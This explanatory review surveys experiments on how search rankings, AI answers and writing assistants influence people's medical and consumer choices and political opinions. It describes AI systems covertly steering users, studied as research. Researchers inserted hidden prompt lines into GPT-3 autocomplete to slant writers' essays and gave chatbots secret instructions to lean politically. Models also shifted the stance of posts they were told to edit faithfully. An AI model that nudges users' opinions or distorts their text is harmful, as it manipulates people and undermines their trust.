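Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 university students about ten treatments, such as cinnamon for diabetes and melatonin for jet lag. The students had to decide whether each treatment helps, does not help or has inconclusive evidence. The researchers could identify mistakes because they took the correct answers from Cochrane Reviews, which combine the results of clinical studies. Five of the treatments help and five do not, so "inconclusive" was always wrong.

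Each student answered without any search results for two of the ten treatments. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two wrong or the reverse. Students could open the results but could not search for anything else.

Students answered 43% of the questions correctly without search results, 65% with mostly correct results, and 23% with mostly wrong ones. Guessing at random among the three options would have scored 33%, so students who saw mostly wrong results did worse than chance. They chose the opposite of the truth 38% of the time, compared with 20% without search results and about 10% with mostly correct ones. Of the twelve students who judged cinnamon without search results, six correctly said that it doesn't help diabetes, but none of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results did.

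The mix of pages again mattered more than their order. Even in the worst condition, two correct pages were available, and one of them was always among the first three results. Accuracy was 23% whether that page came first or third. With mostly correct results, accuracy was 70% when the first result was correct and 59% when the first two were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

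If these percentages held for any mixture of the two kinds of page, searching would improve accuracy on average as long as fewer than about 52% of searches returned the mostly wrong kind. But errors aren't spread evenly across questions. Pogacar and colleagues cite an analysis of a major search engine in which about 81% of the top ten results said that the treatment helped. Such a page resembles the mostly correct condition when the treatment works and the mostly wrong condition when it doesn't. Such an engine could therefore raise people's average accuracy while misleading most of those who ask about useless treatments.

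Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, updated the task and tested 261 people on three of the same treatments: melatonin, antioxidants for female infertility, and traction for back pain. One group searched with ten links. A second group also saw an AI Overview, which the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked about the treatment directly. A third group saw the same overview plus a chatbot that coached people in checking sources but didn't answer the question.

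The coaching did not significantly improve accuracy. Bink and colleagues suggest that people talked to the chatbot instead of looking at results, and that they preferred to believe that a treatment works. The students in 2017 had also leaned toward believing this. When a treatment was useless, those with search results called the evidence inconclusive more often (40%) than they said the treatment doesn't help (33%).

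### A car that the model got wrong

Even if eight of ten search results are wrong, the other two contradict them, but a single AI answer may include nothing that contradicts its errors. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when such an answer is wrong in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. The study used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, and was formally published in 2025 as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*.

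Participants ran an imaginary delivery service and made five choices, each between two cars, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and 51 used a search tool that returned text from GPT-3.5. The first four choices involved popular cars that the model usually described correctly. The last involved a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

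On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 92% with ordinary search and 95% with the language model. People using the language model took about half as long, averaging 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4. On the last choice, accuracy was 93% with ordinary search and 47% with the language model.

The 47% figure overstates how well people resisted wrong answers, because some of them had received a correct one. Of the 30 people who asked the tool a single question about the last pair, the 23 who got a wrong answer all chose the wrong car, and the 7 who got a right answer all chose the right one. Nobody who saw a wrong figure asked about it again, even though the cargo space the model gave for a large car was oddly small. People in the two groups rated their search tools as equally reliable.

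In a second experiment with 120 people and an older model, GPT-3, only 26% chose correctly on the hard task. That rose to 53% when the tool marked in red the figures to which the model had assigned a low probability, mostly because the marking prompted people to ask again.

These error rates can't be applied to current models, since the researchers picked the 4Runner because GPT-3.5 got it wrong. The way people treat the answers may have changed less than the models have. Still, reading a car's dimensions is unusually easy to delegate, and participants earned a flat fee however well they chose.

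### A wrong answer compared with what?

People who accept a single answer without checking it are right about as often as the answer is, so they choose worse if they would have been right more often without it. On the car task, people using ordinary search made the right choice more than 90% of the time, so a language model with an error rate of even 10% would probably have made their choices worse.

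People can also choose better with AI than with ordinary search. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to find the best of three smartphones or theme parks, by criteria the researchers had set. On the theme parks, where relevant information was harder to find, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39% of Google users. ChatGPT users also finished sooner. Only 12% of them visited another website, whereas 73% of Google users did.

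The table puts the experiments side by side.

| Task | Accuracy in the comparison group | Accuracy with the material tested |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatments, three options (Pogacar and colleagues) | 43%, no search results | 65% with mostly correct results, 23% with mostly wrong results |
| Popular cars, two options (Spatharioti and colleagues) | 92%, ordinary search | 95% with usually correct AI answers |
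| The 4Runner, two options (Spatharioti and colleagues) | 93%, ordinary search | 47% with often wrong AI answers |
| Theme parks, three options (Nuremberg Institute) | 39%, Google | 59% with ChatGPT's own answers |

Guessing would score 33% on the theme park task, so the Google users did only slightly better than chance. Checking several websites protects people only if they can find the relevant facts and put them together. The ChatGPT users rarely visited outside websites but made better choices on this task, though the same habit looks careless when ChatGPT's answer is wrong.

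A similar comparison would matter most for health questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) evaluated Google's AI Overviews on questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with detailed marking criteria from physicians. Some of the criteria describe specific inaccurate or harmful statements. About 22% of the roughly 2,000 overviews that the researchers could check against these criteria contained at least one such statement. The rate ranged from 13% for questions about emergencies to 35% for questions that tested how much detail to give.

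That doesn't mean 22% of people who read an overview will make a bad decision, because an overview can include a mistake and still give the right advice. The questions also averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search, and people who search without an overview read pages with errors too. The theme-park experiment let ChatGPT give its usual mix of right and wrong information, then scored people's choices. A similar experiment with AI Overviews and medical decisions would show whether errors in the overviews lead people to make more mistakes than the links underneath do.

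## Does writing with a slanted AI assistant change the writer's views?

Summaries, reviews and ranked links give people material for forming an opinion, while a writing assistant suggests words as they express one. Jakesch and colleagues call the assistant's influence latent persuasion. When a language model suggests some opinions more often than others, writers find those opinions easier to express and may end up holding them. Unlike ordinary persuasion, this doesn't require anyone to compose a message to win over an audience. A company could build the slant into its model by accident, without anyone there knowing.

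An assistant can change a text without changing the writer's mind. Someone in a hurry might accept a sentence praising zoos, post it and still dislike zoos. Experiments therefore have to measure writers' opinions separately from what they write.

### A hidden instruction

Jakesch and colleagues built a copy of a Reddit discussion page about whether social media is good for society and asked 1,506 Americans to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote without help. Another 508 had an assistant slanted in favour of social media, and 491 had one slanted against it.

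The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. Whenever a writer paused, the software sent GPT-3 the draft with a hidden line in front, such as "Explain why social media is good for society". The model then continued the draft as if it were an essay making that case. This worked unless a writer argued firmly for the other side, in which case the suggestions began to follow the writer's view. To prevent this, the team inserted a second hidden line just before the writer's latest sentence, telling the model to continue with the side the team had chosen. The software removed both lines before showing the suggestion, which appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing it.

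Other people judged a sample of the suggestions. They found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. Of the suggestions that only finished a sentence the writer had begun, 62% supported the intended side. This slant is much stronger than most real products are likely to have. The team chose it to find out what such an assistant could do.

### What people wrote

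A separate group of 500 people labelled the sentences in the posts. People in the control group argued that social media is good for society in 28% of their sentences, that it is bad in 38%, and both or neither in the rest. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad.

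Those ratios almost certainly describe odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), not shares of sentences. Doubling 38% would give 76%, but the critical group's average score was only about 0.29 below the control group's on the scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The average could not be that high if 76% of sentences argued "bad". The ratios also come from a logistic regression, which compares odds. Doubling the odds raises 38% to about 55%, and multiplying them by 2.04 raises 28% to about 44%. The assistants therefore added 16 or 17 percentage points to the side they favoured, a large change but well short of doubling the share of sentences.

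Some of that change was text the model wrote. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its text, accepted 11.5% whole and wrote the other 25% or so jointly with it. A quarter of people accepted nothing, and a tenth let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

If accepted sentences leaned as heavily as the sampled suggestions did, these shares imply that the accepted text moved the average score by roughly 0.20 to 0.25 points, out of the observed 0.29. The true contribution is probably smaller, because people tended to accept suggestions they already agreed with and might have written something similar anyway. Still, the estimate shows that the text can shift a lot without a large shift in anyone's thinking.

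Paid participants also have a reason to accept suggestions quickly and move on. The assistant shifted the writing by 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 points (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. Haste therefore explains only part of the effect. However, people chose their own pace, so the slower writers may have differed from the faster ones in other ways, such as how much they enjoy writing.

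### What they said afterwards

The survey that followed is better evidence about people's opinions. In it, 45% of people with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Across all the answers, the favourable assistant had an effect of d = 0.22 and the critical one d = 0.19. The effect on the writing was d = 0.5, so opinions shifted less than half as much as the text did.

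Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Random assignment, with about 500 people in each group, still makes the average effect credible. But without a baseline, the experiment can't show whether a few people changed their minds a lot or many changed theirs a little.

The team had to rely on participants' recollections of their earlier views, which the slant had also influenced. This weakens the finding that people accepted more suggestions when they agreed with the assistant, because someone who accepted most of the suggestions might wrongly remember having agreed all along.

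No group wrote with a balanced assistant, but the two slants moved opinions in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts, as with Xu and colleagues' health summaries. A general effect of using an assistant would have moved both groups in the same direction. The two groups ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart in the survey, and only the slant can explain that gap.

A neutral assistant would still have been a useful comparison, and it isn't hard to include one. In the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*, people wrote evaluations of two similar job candidates from memory while an assistant suggested phrases that stressed one candidate's competence or warmth. A control group received neutral phrases.

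The experiment also covered only one topic, which the team picked partly because few people have entrenched views on it. The experiment did not test whether an assistant could change someone's views on a question such as the death penalty.

### Five more topics

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so this was largely the same team testing its own result.

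In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions about unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

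People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range. The assistant also changed opinions more than a fixed list of the same arguments did.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which filled the largest gap in the 2023 design. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who received them shifted toward the position the suggestions favored, while the control group's opinions did not change.

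The stable control group makes it unlikely that something other than the assistant caused the change. The gap of several weeks made people less likely to remember their first answer and either stick to it or deliberately move away from it. The result also no longer depends on a single question on which many people are undecided.

Each topic had only one slant, though, so these experiments lack the best feature of the 2023 study, a comparison between opposite assistants. The first experiment could not show whether an assistant that argued against standardised testing would have shifted views by a different amount, or whether a balanced one would also have made people keener on testing. The second experiment used liberal slants on some topics and conservative slants on others. This makes it less likely that using an assistant, whatever its slant, caused the shifts, because that effect would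 have to favour different political sides on different topics.

### The people who accepted nothing

About 30% of the people who wrote with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions. Their opinions also shifted toward the assistant's position, according to Dolan. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports a shift among such people across the topics in the study, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to the question about testing.

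This result is important if it holds, because these people had not used the assistant's sentences and so could not have changed their views to match them. But people chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who declined were not a random sample of their group. Comparing them with everyone who wrote unaided would understate the shift if they declined because they disagreed with the assistant, and overstate it if they declined because they already favoured testing and had plenty to say. The fairest test compares the change in their opinions with the change among similar people in the control group.

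Williams-Ceci told Dolan that mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough to change writers' views. That seems right, though "mere exposure" understates what happened. People had to read a suggestion to decide against it, and they did so while working out what to say.

### Reading instead of thinking

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it. They interviewed each person straight afterwards: they replayed the session on screen, paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what the person had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

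In most accounts, the writer stopped typing to plan the next sentence, and a suggestion appeared beside the cursor within a second or two. One participant said of the interruption, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then judged whether the suggestion was acceptable. Many kept it if they broadly agreed with it, or if it merely didn't contradict what they had planned to say. They then made it their own by changing a word, adding an example or explaining why they agreed. One writer accepted a general claim that social media connects people and then felt the need to support it with a personal story.

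In what Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing, writers consider whether they agree with each sentence the assistant suggests instead of asking what they think about the subject. They can accept only suggestions they agree with and still produce a one-sided essay, because the assistant chose which points to suggest. One participant had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health, explaining that "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong."

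The logs fit this account in some respects. On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in around 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. In the control group, pauses long enough to trigger a suggestion would have added up to 72 seconds. The difference suggests that people spent at least 37 seconds reading and judging suggestions.

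Bhat and colleagues then sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness and access to news. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it. Across all topics and both assistants, how often a topic came up in the suggestions explained 85% of the variation in how much people wrote about it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by about four, or by 1.65 when counting only the words that people typed themselves.

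These figures overstate the suggestions' effect. The model continued what the writer had just typed, so a person who began a sentence about addiction would get a suggestion about addiction. The topic would then appear in both the suggestion and the writer's words, even if the suggestion had no influence. Some topics, such as keeping up with friends, also come up often in any discussion of social media. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The safest comparison is between the randomly assigned groups. In that comparison, the favourable assistant led people to write more about benefits than the control group did, and the critical assistant led them to write more about harms.

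The interviews relied on people's explanations of their own behavior, which can be wrong, although the replay gave participants something concrete to remember. With 19 participants, the interviews can show that some people write in a particular way, but not how common it is. At least three found the assistant mainly a nuisance. One, a trained writer, typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing.

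### Information, deference or self-persuasion

People might change their minds partly because the suggestions tell them something new. One of the interviewed writers said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. But if that were the whole explanation, reading the arguments in a list should have changed views about as much as seeing them in suggestions, and it changed them less.

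The comparison is not quite decisive, because people with the assistant may have read the same arguments more carefully. A reader can skim a list in a few seconds and forget it, whereas the assistant's suggestions appear one at a time, when the writer is looking for something to say. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to measure or equalise how much attention both groups paid to the arguments.

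Another possibility is that people defer to an assistant that seems knowledgeable. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of the people whose views the assistant supported said it had expertise. Even among people whose views it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked expertise. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed took the assistant's well-made sentences as a sign that their author had researched the subject. This writer eventually began accepting suggestions after reading only the beginning of each.

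But Jakesch and colleagues found little in participants' comments to suggest that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant. Participants also rated its expertise after writing with it, so being persuaded may have led some to rate it more highly. None of these experiments varied how expert the assistant appeared. An experiment could test the idea directly by telling some participants that the same suggestions came from a basic phone keyboard.

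A third set of explanations is that the act of writing changes the writer's views. According to self-perception theory, people with no firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have done, so someone who has just written five sentences against social media may conclude that they dislike it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they notice that their essay and their opinion disagree, and they change the opinion to match. Another possibility, which psychologists call biased scanning, is that writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, so those are the ones people think of when they answer the survey.

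Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. Self-perception and dissonance do not easily explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, unless the assistant had slanted the sentences they wrote themselves. That could have happened, because suggested topics turned up in people's own words. Biased scanning does not require this assumption, because a person can reject a sentence about addiction and still be thinking about addiction a few minutes later. It also fits the account of a writer who told Bhat and colleagues that the suggestions had drawn attention to the drawbacks and away from the advantages. On present evidence it is the simplest explanation, although it is hard to separate from ordinary learning.

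Some people argued against the assistant's suggestions, including two interviewed writers who answered favourable suggestions with criticism. If writing persuades the writer, these people's views should have moved further from the assistant's, and an average across all participants would hide that shift.

Researchers could use the replay tool to test whether authorship matters by showing one group a recording of someone else's session, with the same suggestions appearing at the same moments, and asking them to judge each suggestion. If the viewers' opinions changed as much as the writers' did, reading and judging the suggestions would be enough to change people's views. A smaller change among viewers would mean that producing the text has an effect of its own.

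### Editing a finished paragraph

Many people use AI to rewrite text that they have already drafted. The model cannot interrupt their ideas as they draft, but it can change what the text says. Several studies in 2026 measured changes in the text or in how readers saw it, but did not test whether the writer's opinion changed.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote about three political proposals. They rated their agreement with each proposal from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the full text. The writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then said which version they preferred.

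Writers changed the AI's paragraph in 23% of cases, mostly in small ways, and preferred it to their own in 63%. About 10,000 other people then read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. When these readers saw the AI versions, they rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. These averages exclude cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph.

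The changes were smaller, but still present, when the model started from the writer's full paragraph instead of only a rating or a list of reasons. In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues added an instruction to preserve the writer's stance. The exaggeration was 7.4 points without the instruction and 6.2 with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The AI version may have been at least as accurate as the person's own paragraph. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion as the difference between how readers saw the two. Somebody who struggles to write may hold a firm opinion but express it weakly. The changes were largest for people whose own writing came across least strongly, and about half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better.

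They may have been right about that, or they may have adopted a more extreme position because it was well put. Asking them to rate their agreement again a few weeks later would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the text can affect other people. In another experiment, the more AI writing distorted the writer's position, the more persuasive readers found it.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a shift toward neutrality instead. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Among those who let it write much of the essay, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without a chatbot.

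That figure is a relative increase, and it comes from comparing groups that weren't randomly assigned. The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but people chose how much to use it, and about half of those with access used it lightly or not at all. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let the chatbot write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 in the control group would avoid this problem, although the difference would probably be smaller.

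Abdulhai and colleagues also gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the essays more than the students had in their own revisions. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

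This example shows that an edit can reverse an argument, but not how often that happens. The main measure was how far each essay moved in an embedding, a numerical representation that places texts with similar content close together. Changes in vocabulary and tone can also move an essay, so a large movement doesn't necessarily mean that its conclusion changed.

### From edited posts to public opinion

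Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured stance more directly in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and atheism, and told the models to keep the voice and meaning of the original. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

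The models still shifted the positions expressed in the posts. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts toward the "in favour" side on every topic in one set except atheism, where it moved them against. The main analysis included only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the midpoint, so these shifts changed how strongly a post argued, and a user could easily accept them. An opponent of feminism would still have posted criticism of feminism, but in a milder form. A model's edits somewhat matched its answers when asked directly for an opinion (correlation 0.41), but on atheism the models' answers were favourable while their edits made posts less favourable.

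AI editing made British paragraphs more extreme, made some American essays more neutral, and pulled posts on many topics toward one side. The tasks and measures differ too much to say that AI editing has one typical effect on stance. But all the results show that asking a model to preserve the meaning does not guarantee that it will.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated what could happen if many people edited their posts in this way. In their model, each person repeatedly updates their opinion:

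new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight that people give to their starting opinion. In the simplest version, an AI edits every post, turning an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν. The model pulls posts toward the position ν, and m is the fraction of the original opinion's distance from ν that survives the edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of editing everyone's starting opinion once, multiplied by:

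(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.80. Editing everyone's starting opinion once would raise the average by 0.04. Repeated editing can raise it more, because people respond to edited posts and then write new posts from their changed opinions, and the AI edits those too. The size of the rise depends on λ, which is higher when people are more stubborn. If λ is 0.3, the 0.04 is multiplied by about 1.9, so opinion settles about 0.08 higher. If λ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.7 and the rise is 0.19. If λ is 0.5, the multiplier is just below 1.

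In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial one. The edits were also real, but the opinions and how they changed were simulated. The calculation assumes that readers take an edited post as the writer's true opinion and keep adjusting to such posts indefinitely.

*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) announced the research in stronger terms than the evidence supports. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likewise warns that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population. The concern is reasonable, but no experiment has yet observed this effect in a population.

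The simulation also lets an edited post influence everyone who reads it except the person who published it, though the autocomplete experiments suggest that the effect on the writer could matter. If approving a rewritten paragraph changes the writer's opinions as writing with suggestions does, the simulation would underestimate the overall shift. An experiment could test this by recording people's opinions some weeks in advance, giving a random half a slanted "improve my post" button and the other half a spelling checker, and then asking for their opinions again.

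## Do chatbot answers shift opinion when nobody has told them to take a side?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the side by arranging the links, picking the snippet or telling a model what to argue. Nobody deliberately slants the answer to an ordinary chatbot question, but it may lean anyway, just as AI editing shifted the stance of posts even though the models were told to preserve the meaning. A default slant is a lean in a model's answers that nobody asked for in the prompt. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a default slant changes opinions, partly because they compare default answers with different things.

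### A chatbot with instructions to lean

For comparison, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a deliberate slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden text added to each message made the chatbot liberal for some people and conservative for others, while a third group used a neutral version.

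In the first task, participants asked about two obscure policies, one that conservatives tend to support (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than an ordinary marriage) and one that liberals tend to support (such as building more multifamily housing). Participants rated each policy on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

On the conservative policies, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift among Democrats by about 2.7, compared with the neutral chatbot. The liberal chatbot cut those odds by more than half in both parties. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds by about four in both parties, but the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect. Fisher and colleagues explain that the neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in a liberal direction on those policies, so the liberal one had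 little to add. Either the neutral chatbot was slanted by default, or it simply informed people about policies they came to like.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They showed the chatbot their plan, received feedback and revised it. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved 5.7 percentage points of the budget out of education and 5.5 points into services for veterans. Republicans who used the liberal one moved 6.6 points out of public safety and 5.0 into education. The three versions of the chatbot used similar persuasion techniques but framed the choice differently. The conservative one, for example, talked more about security.

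A mild instruction has a smaller effect, even with recent models. Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 in their side experiment on social media. The favourable chatbot left attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more positive than the balanced one did.

### Summaries of a strike and a student protest

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's default slant can shift readers' opinions comes from a preregistered experiment in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two historical events. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. The protests led universities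 to set up ethnic studies departments.

Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions taken from survey data. All the AI summaries were factually accurate but differed in emphasis.

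Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
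| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The shift of 0.10 points is 2.5% of the scale's range. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the senior author, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment did not test this, because participants read at most two summaries.

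The result for default summaries is also less secure than the result for liberal ones. The liberal summaries shifted the opinions of liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The default summaries had no detectable effect in any of the three groups. Small samples could explain this, because an experiment a third as large would usually miss an effect of d = 0.14. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. If that is right, the overall difference may be partly due to chance, such as a few more liberals being assigned to read the default summaries.

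The choice of events also matters because both were protests for causes the left tends to support. A more vivid or sympathetic account would probably move readers leftward whether or not the model leans left on other subjects. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended to frame anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots in a liberal way, but they did not test those summaries on readers.

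### Ordinary conversations about politics

A conversation gives a chatbot's default slant more time to influence the user, and an early experiment suggested that this slant could affect votes. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the presumptive presidential nominees. Of these, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers told the models to discuss the candidates' policies and did not ask them to persuade anyone. Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

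The 3.9-point increase in the lead corresponds to a net movement of between 2% and 4% of participants, because a voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes. Of the people who began neutral, 24% moved to Biden. Nearly a fifth of Trump's supporters became less firm in their support.

The models did favour Biden in these conversations, and neutral voters moved further when the answers favoured Biden more. But the headline figure compares people before and after a conversation about policy, which also informs them. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which feature of the conversations changed people's choices.

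A later experiment was better suited to isolating the slant, and it found no effect. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, 2025, since revised with newer models) first measured the political positions that 43 models express, then picked the models that leaned furthest left and right on each of four topics. On gun control, for example, the liberal side included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and the conservative side included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

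The 1,523 participants considered a proposal on each topic. Before saying whether they supported it, they either talked with a model for three minutes or had no conversation. Some models were told to argue a side, and others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Another group talked with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was told to present both sides.

Models that were not told to take a side shifted people's opinions by −0.2 percentage points toward the side the models leaned to, which is no detectable effect (p = 0.83). Instructing the models to argue for that side added 10.6 points. The balanced conversation did not change people's opinions compared with having no conversation.

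The result limits how large the effect could be but does not show that it is zero. Aldahoul and colleagues decided in advance what size of effect would be meaningful, and their confidence interval excludes an effect that large. Their published figures imply that this threshold was about 4 percentage points and that the interval extends to about 1.4, so a shift of one point is still possible. The studies they cite found that campaign advertising has a similar effect on vote choice, between 0.7 and 2.3 points.

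The limit is also looser for any lean that all the models share. Comparing liberal-leaning models with conservative-leaning ones would miss a shared lean, because both would push people the same way. Comparing each kind of model with the groups that had a balanced conversation or none is a fairer test. Those differences were also close to zero, but their intervals leave room for a shared liberal push as large as 3 to 4 points. The small default effect that Shu and colleagues found would fall within that range.

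Different chatbots may shift opinion in similar ways. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, with the model as a discussion partner, and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations changed people's views, and the six models had similar effects. Those effects differed significantly between models on only one of the twelve topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

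### Chatbots against web search

People who don't ask a chatbot often search the web instead, so for many purposes web search is the most practical comparison. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, which reports an experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics before and after the research, so the topics they hadn't researched served as a control.

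Researching with a chatbot or a search engine made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and the two tools helped about equally. In the researchers' statistical model, the gain was 0.26 and the difference between the tools was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To show that the tools are practically equivalent, this interval would have to fit inside the range the researchers defined as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05. It is wider than that range, but the researchers mistakenly take this as evidence of equivalence because the interval contains the whole range. The data are still compatible with chatbots having taught people anywhere from about a third less to about half more than search engines did.

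Other experiments have found similar results for knowledge. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey compared how much people learned about American crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google and with no help. People learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, and about as much as with Google.

Attitudes also moved in the British experiment. On the topics people had researched, they agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 in the same kind of model. The shift was nearly the same for chatbots and search engines, so the chatbots moved people to the left compared with no research but had no detectable slant compared with a web search. The facts may favour progressive positions on these four topics, or both tools may draw on sources that lean that way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

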